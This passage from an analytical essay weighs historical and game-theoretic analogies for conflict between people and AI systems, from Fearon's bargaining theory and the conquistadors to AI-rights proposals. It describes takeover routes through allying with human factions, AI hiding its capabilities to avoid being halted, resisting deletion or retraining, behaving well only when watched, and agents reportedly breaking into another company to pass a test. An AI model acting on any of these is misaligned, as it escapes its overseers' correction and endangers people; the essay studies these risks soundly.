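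Hostile countries usually avoid war because fighting is expensive. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) shows that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Goldstein applies this theory to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power.

In one of his examples, two sides dispute resources worth 100 units. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20 units. The winner would get the remaining 80, so war is worth 40 to each side on average. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war.

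Rational opponents might still fight for three reasons:

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff.
- Commitment problems: a fair deal exists, but one side cannot trust the other to keep it.
- Indivisible stakes: the sides are fighting over something they cannot share.

Fearon thinks that private information and commitment problems are essentially the only explanations for war. Most stakes are divisible in practice, since one side can compensate the other with money or concessions on other issues. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a given dispute ends in war is almost a matter of chance. Fearon's theory can therefore identify dangerous situations better than it can predict wars.

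#### Private information

Suppose each side in the same dispute believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each expects 56 units from war and will not accept less, but there are only 100 to divide. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent.

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war more than human enemies usually do. The two sides have never fought one, benchmark scores are little help in predicting the winner, and each side may analyse evidence in very different ways. People might also be overconfident because they cannot imagine AI systems as anything but docile servants.

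Mohseni adds that a highly capable AI system has a reason to hide its ability if people would halt it once they discovered how capable it was. An AI system with good aims may have the same reason if it values continuing to operate, so concealment would not prove bad intent. Mohseni recommends that developers not halt a system for its capability alone.

People can study a potential AI opponent in ways that no general has been able to study an enemy. They can copy it, put the copy through thousands of simulated crises and examine its internal workings. Better testing could therefore reduce private information, which is a likely cause of conflict between people and AI systems.

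#### Commitment problems

Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against AI systems today. War would be worth 64 units to people and 16 to the AI systems, so both would do better with a permanent 70–30 split in people's favour. But if everyone expects the chances to reverse within a few years, war would then be worth 64 to the AI systems, and they could demand at least that much, leaving people with at most 36. People who foresee this may prefer to fight now for an average of 64, unless the AI systems can bind themselves to the original split.

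Shifts in power between countries have contributed to wars. Some historians think Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from becoming stronger. Goldstein expects a larger and faster shift with AI, because more computing power reliably improves models, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. AI systems that expected people to attack before the systems became stronger would have a reason to attack first.

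Fear alone could cause a conflict. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people either trust an AI system or try to shut it down, and the system either cooperates or fights. If the system has no incentive of its own to fight, both peace and conflict can be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. If it does have that incentive, conflict is the only stable outcome.

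Commitment problems seem the most likely of Fearon's causes of war to apply to people and AI systems. Retraining makes them worse, since a model that agreed to a deal may have different aims a month later, or the company may have replaced it. But people build the AI systems and can decide how fast they improve, while Sparta could not control how fast Athens grew. Goldstein recommends capping improvements in capability, and Mohseni argues that people should build ways to bind AI systems to future terms while they can still halt the transition to more capable ones.

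The same problem could arise between human governments if one of them owned the country of geniuses. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state with powerful AI could convince others that it would not overrun them. One option is to write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models are trained to follow. Other states would need a way to verify the rules, and training does not always make models follow them.

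#### Indivisible stakes

People and AI systems could divide control over an off switch, for example by requiring a court order to use it, even though the switch itself seems impossible to share because people either can turn a system off or cannot. Goldstein sees a different difficulty, which is that a deal over off switches or self-improvement changes the balance of power on which it rests. A system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and one that wins the right to improve itself becomes stronger. Fearon made the same point about strategic high ground. The obstacle is again that neither side can trust the other after the deal.

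#### Limits on a war

Countries at war often limit the fighting, for example by sparing civilians or not crossing a river, because they expect the enemy to do the same. Goldstein thinks this would be hard with AI systems, which may have no civilians, cities or land for humans to spare in return. He suggests creating equivalents, for instance by giving AI systems a physical state, perhaps in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a data centre.

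An Antarctic state for AI systems could give both sides a border to respect. But if it had its own power stations and chip factories, it would not depend on people in the way that protects them in Mohseni's model. Goldstein also favours more trade, supported by legal rights for AI systems. By the same reasoning, trade protects people only while they have something to sell that AI systems cannot get elsewhere. Trade would protect the owners of scarce chip factories for longer than it would protect most people.

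#### When bargaining no longer applies

Some critics doubt that there would be anyone to bargain with. When Goldstein introduced *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on LessWrong, a commenter replied that an AI disaster might be more like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein accepts a version of this limit in the paper. His theory does not cover AI systems vastly stronger than people, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, as when people step on anthills.

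Amodei's geniuses may be beyond that limit. He writes that if a country that controlled them fought one without comparable AI, the war would be like one between humans and mice. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would deter such a country, since its AI might find the other side's submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Bargaining theory is therefore most useful for an earlier period, when AI systems are strong enough to fight but could still lose a great deal.

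### Criticism of the essay

Quartz described Amodei's essay as a positioning statement by the head of a company that is racing to build the technology he warns about. That conflict of interest is a good reason to check conclusions that would benefit Anthropic, but it does not show that they are wrong. Amodei lists AI companies among those who might abuse AI to seize power, though he ranks them below governments. Quartz also describes the AI systems as "coordinating flawlessly", whereas Amodei claims only that the copies could work together as people do. Comparing AI systems to a country encourages such exaggeration because people habitually speak of a country as if it were one person.

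The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, objects to Amodei's description of some people who are more worried than he is as "quasi-religious". He calls this an attack on their status that avoids their arguments. He also thinks Amodei's essay is short-sighted, because Amodei implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops once AI reaches the level of the geniuses. This second objection is partly fair. Amodei does describe each generation of AI building the next, but the adviser in his thought experiment assesses a country whose abilities stay fixed. The growth Mowshowitz has in mind also makes commitment problems so severe.

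Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, considers Amodei's remedies more valuable than his warnings. Amodei recommends refusing to sell advanced chips to China and giving democracies AI strong enough to resist autocracies, to counter the danger that a state will use AI to seize power. These are the usual responses to a hostile country, and they require democracies to stay ahead. Hostile AI calls for more caution, because a larger "country of geniuses" protects its owner only if the AI systems in it are loyal.

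In an interview, Patel asked Amodei why China and America could not both have such a country. The essay's two concerns are that the leading power might extend its lead by using each generation of AI to build the next, and that even evenly matched powers could use AI to repress their own people.

Amodei acknowledges the tension between moving carefully and staying ahead. He proposes slowing autocracies by denying them chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead to use for safety work. Companies within democracies would still race one another, so he wants common laws to restrain them. In a later post, he notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to the country of geniuses in that time.

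## AI systems compared to conquerors, rival species and aliens

Amodei's imaginary country has 50 million inhabitants, but some real invaders arrived with a few hundred men and overthrew empires. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, describes three conquerors of the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought an AI system could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined.

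### Conquest by small forces

| Conqueror | Own force | Target | Circumstances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men on landing in 1519, 1,000 by the final assault | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Revolt by local cities, then smallpox | The capital fell in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was larger | Civil war and an epidemic | He captured the emperor in 1532, and Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
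| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies, but no epidemic or civil war | Portugal held the key ports by 1513 |

Technology partly explains the conquerors' success. The Spanish had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs and Incas, and the Portuguese had better ships. But the advantage was limited. Kokotajlo said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload, so the men mostly fought with swords. Many switched from metal armour to Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did.

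Kokotajlo attributes the rest of the conquerors' success to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been capturing ports along the African coast for a century. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and he used much the same method. He approached the Inca emperor with promises of peace, killed his attendants and took him hostage. The Incas had never dealt with Europeans before. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left.

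He may be right, but for a different reason. Cities that resented Aztec rule could see Cortés as a useful outsider, whereas 500 well-armed men from a neighbouring city would have looked like another group trying to rule them. AI systems might have the same appeal to people who fear a rival government more than they fear AI.

Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems could take over with modest advantages, such as better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda. They might advise one human faction, help it defeat another that has no AI advisers, and end up in charge without fighting people directly. He also points out that the conquerors were badly divided. Cortés was disobeying orders, and during his campaign he had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. Quarrels among AI systems would therefore not necessarily prevent a takeover.

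### What historians dispute

Very few of the people who besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, were Spanish. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had 80,000 to 200,000 local allies in the final assault. Oxford University Press' *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than 1 per cent and says that most of the others had been Aztec subjects. These allies made their own decisions. Tens of thousands of them went home in late June 1521, after the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68. They returned in July, when the defenders were retreating.

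The most important allies of the Spanish were the people of Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought the Spanish before joining them. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that local empires generally taxed the cities they defeated but let them govern themselves, so the Tlaxcaltecs did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. They kept some self-government for the rest of the century, so their choice seems to have been less foolish than it looks in hindsight.

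The conquest also took much longer than is popularly believed. Fighting in and around the former Aztec Empire continued for 26 years after Tenochtitlan fell. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few Spaniards brought down great empires with amazing speed. Publishers Weekly's review describes the conquest, in his account, as in many ways a civil war between natives. The story of a miraculous victory comes largely from the conquerors, who wrote to promote themselves.

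Kokotajlo can accept most of what historians say about allies, because in his talk he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which an invader persuades people to obey and each victory brings in allies for the next battle. The slow pace of conquest is a bigger problem for his claim that small forces can conquer quickly. A takeover that lasted decades would give people many chances to reverse it. Even so, the Aztec emperor was a hostage within months of Cortés's landing and dead after about 15 months, so a society can lose its leadership long before an invader controls its territory.

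Other critics think the conquerors succeeded mainly because of disease. European diseases eventually killed perhaps 90 per cent of the native population of the Americas. Before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Smallpox reached central Mexico during Cortés's campaign, probably with the force sent to arrest him. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox killed Cortés's allies too, that the defenders of Tenochtitlan still fought hard, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. He also argues that even 90 per cent deaths would not change the conclusion much, because an empire that had outnumbered its invaders 10,000 to one would still outnumber them 1,000 to one.

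This calculation accounts only for the number of people an epidemic kills. Epidemics also kill commanders, ruin harvests and start fights over who should rule, so a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may keep much less than a tenth of its strength. But the 90 per cent figure covers about a century of epidemics, and the empires that Cortés and Pizarro attacked had not yet suffered most of those deaths. This dispute does not apply to Afonso, but he captured ports and did not try to rule the empires behind them.

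The evidence supports the claim that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society that is already divided or in crisis, which is narrower than Kokotajlo's original claim. How often such attempts succeed is unknown. When a listener asked Kokotajlo about failed conquistadors, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and starved, and he did not know how many had failed elsewhere.

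### Allies matter more than numbers

The conquests suggest that numbers are not the decisive factor. Karnofsky's argument starts with hundreds of millions of AI copies, whereas Cortés started with 500 men and gained a hundred thousand allies in Mexico. Comparing the two sides' strength on the day he landed would have wrongly predicted his defeat. By the same reasoning, a thousand AI instances that could win over a government might be more dangerous than a million that could not.

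Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, compared AI systems to the conquistadors in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thought that human factions, each trying to come out ahead, might carry out much of humanity's subjugation themselves. An essay from the Hoover Institution objects to picturing machines on one side and humans on the other, arguing that AI's effects will depend on how people choose to use it. The history of Mexico supports that objection but is hardly reassuring, since divisions among their opponents allowed the Spanish to win.

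In the same interview, Patel mentioned the British East India Company, which allied with one Indian kingdom against another until it controlled the subcontinent. According to a book review from the Lowy Institute, there were never more than 2,000 British traders in India in this period, yet by 1803 the company had an army of nearly 200,000, twice the size of Britain's own. Most of the soldiers were Indians, paid largely with taxes the company collected in India. An AI population that paid people to help it, as Karnofsky imagines, would not need them to believe in its cause either.

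Historians and political scientists more often compare the East India Company to the firms that build AI. Allison Stanger argues that technology companies, especially AI companies, are repeating colonisation at a faster pace (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The historian William Dalrymple makes a related argument in a 2026 essay for the New York Times (republished by DT Next). About 40 per cent of members of the British Parliament owned shares in the East India Company. In 1773 the state had to rescue it with £1.4 million because so much public credit depended on it, and Parliament took 85 years to bring it under control.

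Dalrymple wants governments to use the law against technology companies, as Britain finally did against the East India Company when it took over the company's territory in 1858. Governments can enforce laws against a company because it has directors, offices and property. They could restrain AI systems only through the companies that run them, which would be difficult for a government that had come to depend on those companies.

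Conquerors normally have a reason to keep their subjects alive because, as Patel said to Shulman, much of the value of a conquered region lies in its people. The comparison understates the danger from AI systems in this respect, since they might have no such reason once machines could do the work for which they now need people.

The comparison with conquerors may also make defeat look more certain than it is. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better ships and guns, but it had time to learn from them and knew what had happened to other countries. It modernised its army and economy and stayed independent. Governments today also know how conquerors have used local divisions. A government that took the comparison seriously would try to make sure that no faction, at home or abroad, had reason to seek an AI system's help against its rivals.

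### The second species argument

Humans control the Earth to a greater extent than any other species because intelligence lets them organise complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argues that more capable AI could reduce humanity to the second most powerful "species". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Ngo calls this the second species argument and gives it four premises:

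1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
2. These systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The second premise could hold even if nobody wants ambitious AI. As *AGI safety from first principles* explains, many training tasks reward a system for pursuing goals, and a goal learned on small tasks may grow in scope as the system becomes more capable. The third premise relies on human wishes being complicated and on developers having only crude tools for shaping what an AI system aims at. For Ngo, the fourth premise depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly people restrict the systems, and how well people cooperate with one another.

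The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much shorter version of the argument, in which AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and "That's scary." He admits that this is "very far from airtight logic". It doesn't explain why the second species would want anything that harms humans. Ngo's second and third premises give a reason, and their strength doesn't depend on his use of the word "species".

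The comparison therefore mostly makes the conclusion vivid, and the premises need support from evidence about real AI systems. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 partly fit the second premise, since they made long and elaborate plans, but only to pass a test. They fit the third better, because OpenAI did not want them to pass the test by breaking into another company.

### Gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humans facing more intelligent machines to gorillas. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide to do with forests. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are.

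People have mostly harmed gorillas without hating them, by clearing land, hunting and spreading disease. Gorillas are therefore a better comparison than a hostile country for AI systems that would harm people only because people were in the way. The comparison also suggests that a balance of power would not help, since gorillas have no way to threaten people.

But individual intelligence explains only part of human power. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich imagines 50 people and 50 capuchin monkeys dropped into an unfamiliar tropical forest without equipment. He would bet on more of the monkeys surviving two years. He argues that humans dominate other animals because they share what they learn and build on it over generations. If he is right, the gorilla comparison is as much about collective ability as about individual intelligence. AI agents can pass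 on discoveries in seconds, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, so a population of them might overtake people before any one agent was much more intelligent than a person.

The main difference from the gorillas' case is that developers design AI models. They can test the models, change their aims or decide against building them, and customers can stop using a model that behaves badly. Gorillas' ancestors had no such control over early humans. Russell's remedy depends on this control. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

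Human selection does not guarantee safe AI systems. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the animals they liked, but the wolves could not work out what the breeders were looking for. A capable model may be able to work out what its developers want and behave well only when it expects to be watched. Developers also select for qualities that can cause trouble, such as the persistence that kept OpenAI's agents working on impossible tasks.

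Animals evolved their fear of death and their desire for territory and status through a long competition for survival. AI systems did not evolve this way and may lack these drives. Some writers expect competition among AI systems to produce something similar. Even without such drives, an agent can try to keep running because it cannot finish its task if it is shut down.

Lacking a survival instinct could make AI systems harder to deter. Training constantly creates and destroys instances, so Shulman expects any goals that last through it to depend little on whether a particular instance survives. Unlike any animal species, a group of AI systems might then accept a war that destroyed nearly all of them, as long as some copies and the means to rebuild survived.

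### Neanderthals

Neanderthals were far more like modern humans than gorillas are. They made tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. Modern humans spread across their territory, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared. If a slight difference in ability was enough to cause this, AI systems would not have to be vastly superior to displace people.

Nobody knows for certain why Neanderthals disappeared. Researchers have proposed competition for food, violence, disease, changes in climate and better cooperation among modern humans. Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry a small amount of their DNA, so they did not vanish completely.

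Two modelling studies suggest that Neanderthals may have died out without being inferior to modern humans. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random variation in births and deaths could have been enough to end them within 10,000 years, even if modern humans had never arrived. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) gave the two groups equal abilities in their model. Bands died out at random and were replaced by other bands, while new bands of modern humans kept arriving from Africa. Neanderthals always disappeared in the end because no new Neanderthal bands arrived to make up their losses.

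These results show what could have happened, and neither rules out that modern humans had an advantage. But they weaken any argument that infers the danger of slightly superior AI directly from the fate of the Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman's model suggests instead that a constantly reinforced group can replace an equally capable one. AI developers can replace every instance that stops running, but people supply these replacements and could stop.

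Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), a podcast episode with Patel, asks why the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos survived when early human species other than ours did not. One possible answer is that chimpanzees stayed in forests and ate different food, while Neanderthals hunted the same animals in the same places as modern humans. AI systems need electricity, land for data centres and materials for chips. Conflict over these resources would be most likely if AI industry grew enough to take them from people, so the amount left for people is a better warning sign than any ranking of intelligence.

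### Aliens

Russell also imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. He argues that people would treat such a warning as an emergency but give much less attention to the possible arrival of superintelligent AI on a similar timescale.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that the arrival of AI was as if aliens had landed and people had not noticed because the aliens spoke such good English. By 2025 he was asking interviewers to imagine that a telescope had spotted an alien invasion due in about ten years. He said that people would be terrified, and that developers are building such beings now.

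Unlike the other comparisons, the alien one includes advance notice. The Aztecs and Incas had almost no time to prepare, and gorillas could not have understood a warning. A society that knows roughly when something powerful will arrive can agree on rules, build defences and decide who will speak for it. However, AI has no known arrival date. Experts disagree by decades about when it will surpass people, and a government that planned for 30 years could be unprepared if it happened in three.

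The comparison to aliens is also a useful reminder that an intelligent being may not want what people want. People wouldn't infer an alien visitor's intentions from a polite greeting, but after months of working with a helpful AI assistant, they may find it harder to keep an open mind about what it wants.

Comparing AI systems to aliens obscures the fact that AI systems exist only because companies build them, while aliens would arrive whatever people did. Someone who pictures an approaching alien fleet will look for weapons or a peace offer, when the simplest defence against AI systems might be to build them more slowly. Companies can also test and retrain AI systems before releasing them, which people could not do with aliens before they landed.

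AI models learn from human writing, which gives them human concepts and many human habits of expression. This makes them easier to talk to and perhaps easier to teach good values. But learning from human writing does not guarantee human motives, since a model can learn to predict what a kind person would write without being kind. Human writing also contains much deceit and cruelty. Researchers therefore have to find out how alien the models are, rather than assume it by comparing them to aliens.

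In 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Developers do not yet know how to create such instincts reliably, but the proposal depends on a kind of control over an AI system's character that people would never have over aliens.

### Aztecs and aliens in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

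Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use several of these comparisons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people would lose to a superintelligence by comparing humanity to Aztecs who watched Spanish ships arrive and could not have guessed what guns would do. Kokotajlo, however, thinks the Spanish won with modest advantages that their enemies soon understood. Historians emphasize the help the Spanish got from local allies, which fits his account better. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence could invent weapons nobody had foreseen does not depend on this comparison, but the conquest of Mexico is weak evidence that such weapons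 would decide the outcome.

In another story, bird-like aliens care deeply about how many stones are in a nest and find it hard to believe that other intelligent beings might not. The story supports the claim that intelligence does not automatically lead to human values. It cannot show which values training will produce, because an author can give invented aliens any values.

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that an AI system trained to be helpful may end up wanting something only loosely connected with helping people, and pursue it once it has the power to do so. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and people ended up with a taste for ice cream and for sweeteners that contain no energy.

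The philosopher Will MacAskill objected in his review of the book that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Evolution involved no foresight and no checks on what creatures wanted. Developers can test a model in many situations, including ones designed to tempt it, and then train it again. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, complained that its argument depends on a sudden jump in AI ability, which the book does little to justify. If ability increases gradually, developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

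Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from weak systems may not carry over. People may not get a chance to correct their errors with a system that can defeat humanity, as they do with weaker ones, so developers will have to get the first such system right without having tested their methods under the same conditions. The disagreement with the reviewers is therefore about how much the last safe system will resemble the first dangerous one. OpenAI's agents did serious damage in July without coming close to a takeover, as one would expect from the reviewers' gradual picture. But a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had continued testing after earlier ones.

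## AI systems compared to immigrants, slaves and prisoners

Most AI agents already work inside human institutions, under rules that people set. Comparisons with immigrants, slaves and prisoners reflect this, while comparisons with conquerors and aliens suggest a threat from outside. But the comparisons with immigrants, slaves and prisoners also imply that AI systems have wants, such as a better life or freedom, that software may not have.

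### Immigrants

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience in Davos in January 2026 that every country would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants would be millions of AIs. In the talk, the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said these AIs can "travel at the speed of light without any need of visas" and would bring benefits, including AI doctors, AI teachers and AI border guards to stop human immigrants.

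Harari then listed three complaints people make about human immigrants: they take jobs, change the local culture and may be politically disloyal. He said all three would definitely be true of AI. He said the AI immigrants would change art, religion and romance, and most would probably be loyal to a company or government in the United States or China. He asked the leaders present whether they would recognise AI systems as legal persons, and warned that it was already too late to ask this about social media, where bots have acted as persons for at least a decade.

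The comparison conveys well how influence can be lost gradually, without any attack. Harari's point about loyalty is its most useful part. A hospital that relies on a foreign company's model also relies on that company's decisions about how to train it and whether to keep offering it. But this kind of loyalty depends on who controls the weights, and a country can change that by running models on its own computers.

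The comparison with immigrants is less reliable for jobs. Immigrants rent homes and buy food, which creates work for other people. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2016 that immigration has very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. AI agents don't spend wages, and the money their work earns goes to their owners and to the suppliers of chips and electricity. So the history of immigration gives little reason to expect AI to be equally harmless to employment.

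AI systems enter a country because a business or government department buys a service, not because they decide to move, so purchasing rules would do more to control them than anything resembling a border. Unlike a person, who lives in one country at a time, a single model can serve a hundred countries, and its developer can change its behaviour in all of them overnight.

Another objection is that Harari's argument gives weight to hostile claims about human migrants. It works best on listeners who already believe those claims, and may leave them more convinced. Harari did say "I'm not sure that's true of all human immigrants", and he criticised the United States for urging countries to close their borders to people but open them to American AI. His reservation is weak, because the claims could still be true of most immigrants. In his defence, the argument requires only that people who worry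 about these things should worry about them more with AI. But comparing AI to imported gas would show the risk of depending on a foreign supplier just as well, without involving migrants.

In the discussion after his talk, Harari also compared AI to mercenaries. In a traditional story that is partly legend, a king of the Britons hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari said that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but overlook it when they plan to have AI fight their wars. Unlike the comparison with immigrants, this one includes the danger of a government arming the newcomers itself, as the king did. Governments can still decide how many weapons to put under AI control.

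### Slaves and servants

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. He credited his brother Josef with the word, which derives from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. In the play, a factory makes workers out of artificial flesh and sells them around the world, and governments use them as soldiers. The robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

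Čapek's robots do not resent their work at first. They turn against people after a scientist at the factory alters some of them to be more like humans. As a defence, the factory's managers think of making robots of different colours and languages in each country so that they will hate one another. Goldstein's proposal to give AI systems national identities is a milder version of this idea. People who compare AI systems to slaves often don't explain why the systems would revolt. Čapek does give his robots a reason, although a play cannot show whether real AI systems would revolt.

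The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people are too ready to see machines as persons. *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, describes how people felt they owed something to a robot because it was shaped like a head and torso, though she considered it a piece of scrap. Her paper about this attracted little notice, so she chose a more provocative title for a later attempt.

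*Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that robots should have no legal or moral responsibility for what they do, because people fully own them and determine their goals, either directly or through the way the robots learn. It also argues that treating robots as human further dehumanises real people and leads to bad decisions about resources and responsibility. At a 2013 conference, Bryson said that many people seem to want AI "equals" over whom they have complete control.

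Bryson opposes owning beings with feelings, despite what the title *Robots should be slaves* suggests. In an update to *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she agrees that nobody should own a moral subject, meaning a being whose interests matter for their own sake. She concludes that people should not manufacture moral subjects, because they will own whatever they manufacture.

Critics can reply that some of the work people want to hand over to machines may require human-level intelligence, and that a machine with such intelligence might be a moral equal. Bryson answers that intelligence alone does not make something a moral subject. A harder problem is that developers may not know whether a system they have built is conscious. Bales points out in *Against Willing Servitude* that several prominent theories connect consciousness with ways of processing information that future AI systems might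 use. Bryson's advice does not cover what an owner should do after building a conscious system by accident.

Her claim that people determine robots' goals also seems too strong now. OpenAI chose how to train its agents, but it did not intend them to pass a test by breaking into another company. Her view of responsibility still holds, since an owner can be liable for a machine it failed to control, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can.

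#### Two separate questions

Whether an AI system has a moral claim to freedom and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. A conscious system might suffer and be unable to hurt anyone, and one that feels nothing might still attack people because they are in the way of its goal. Comparing AI systems to slaves makes this distinction easy to miss, because enslaved people had both a moral claim to freedom and a reason to fight for it.

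A measure that helps with one problem can make the other worse. Designing AI systems to enjoy serving people could make them safer, but Bales argues that it would violate their autonomy if they had moral status. Bryson's advice not to build moral subjects avoids the moral problem but does not reduce the danger, because an AI system can be capable and have bad goals without having feelings.

### Salib and Goldstein's argument for AI rights

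*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) makes the strongest argument for giving AI systems rights as a safety measure, and the argument does not depend on whether the systems can suffer. It concerns systems with roughly human abilities whose goals partly conflict with people's. People could not reliably control such systems, but the systems could not be sure of winning a war.

Under present law, AI systems are property, and a company may delete or retrain them. It has good reason to, because a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The system has an equally good reason to resist, since either action would prevent it from achieving its goals. It would expect the police and the government to help the company, so it might see people in general as a threat. Everyone would then share the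 risk of retaliation for a decision that benefits the company.

Salib and Goldstein represent this conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently, because a lesser attack would invite revenge. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or retraining the AI systems. Each cell of the table lists the AI systems' payoff first and the humans' second.

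| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AI systems, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if they ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma with much larger stakes than the one Kundu and colleagues gave to language models.

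Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack is worth more than peace and that being attacked without fighting back is the worst outcome. Only the order of the outcomes matters, not the exact numbers. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,500, peace would be stable without any new rights. They accept that other games might describe the situation and say that they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

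#### Why protection alone would not be enough

Threatening to punish AI systems would achieve little, because they already expect people to shut them down. Giving them a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed is more promising. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right raises the systems' payoff from obeying people who exploit them to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. Attacking would bring the systems only 1,000, so they would obey.

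Under this peace, people would be less safe if they stopped exploiting the systems and left them alone, because the systems could then get 5,000 by attacking.

The arrangement is also fragile. To keep the peace, people must give up more than 1,000 to the AI systems and still have more than 3,000 left, because otherwise they would rather leave the systems alone. So no protective right works unless the original prize for a surprise attack is above 4,000. Because every gain for the AI systems is a loss for people, the systems would also have reason to expect people to withdraw the right later.

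#### How contracts would change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then make small bargains that a court can enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. They could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

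Trade of this kind makes both sides richer. Suppose a seller values some goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Salib and Goldstein count this as a payoff of 3 for each side, compared with 1 each if they don't trade. A court makes it unprofitable for either side to take what the other provides and give nothing back, which each would otherwise be tempted to do.

A successful attack wins 5,000 but ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly, with each trade giving each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side's payoffs total 5,001.

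| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

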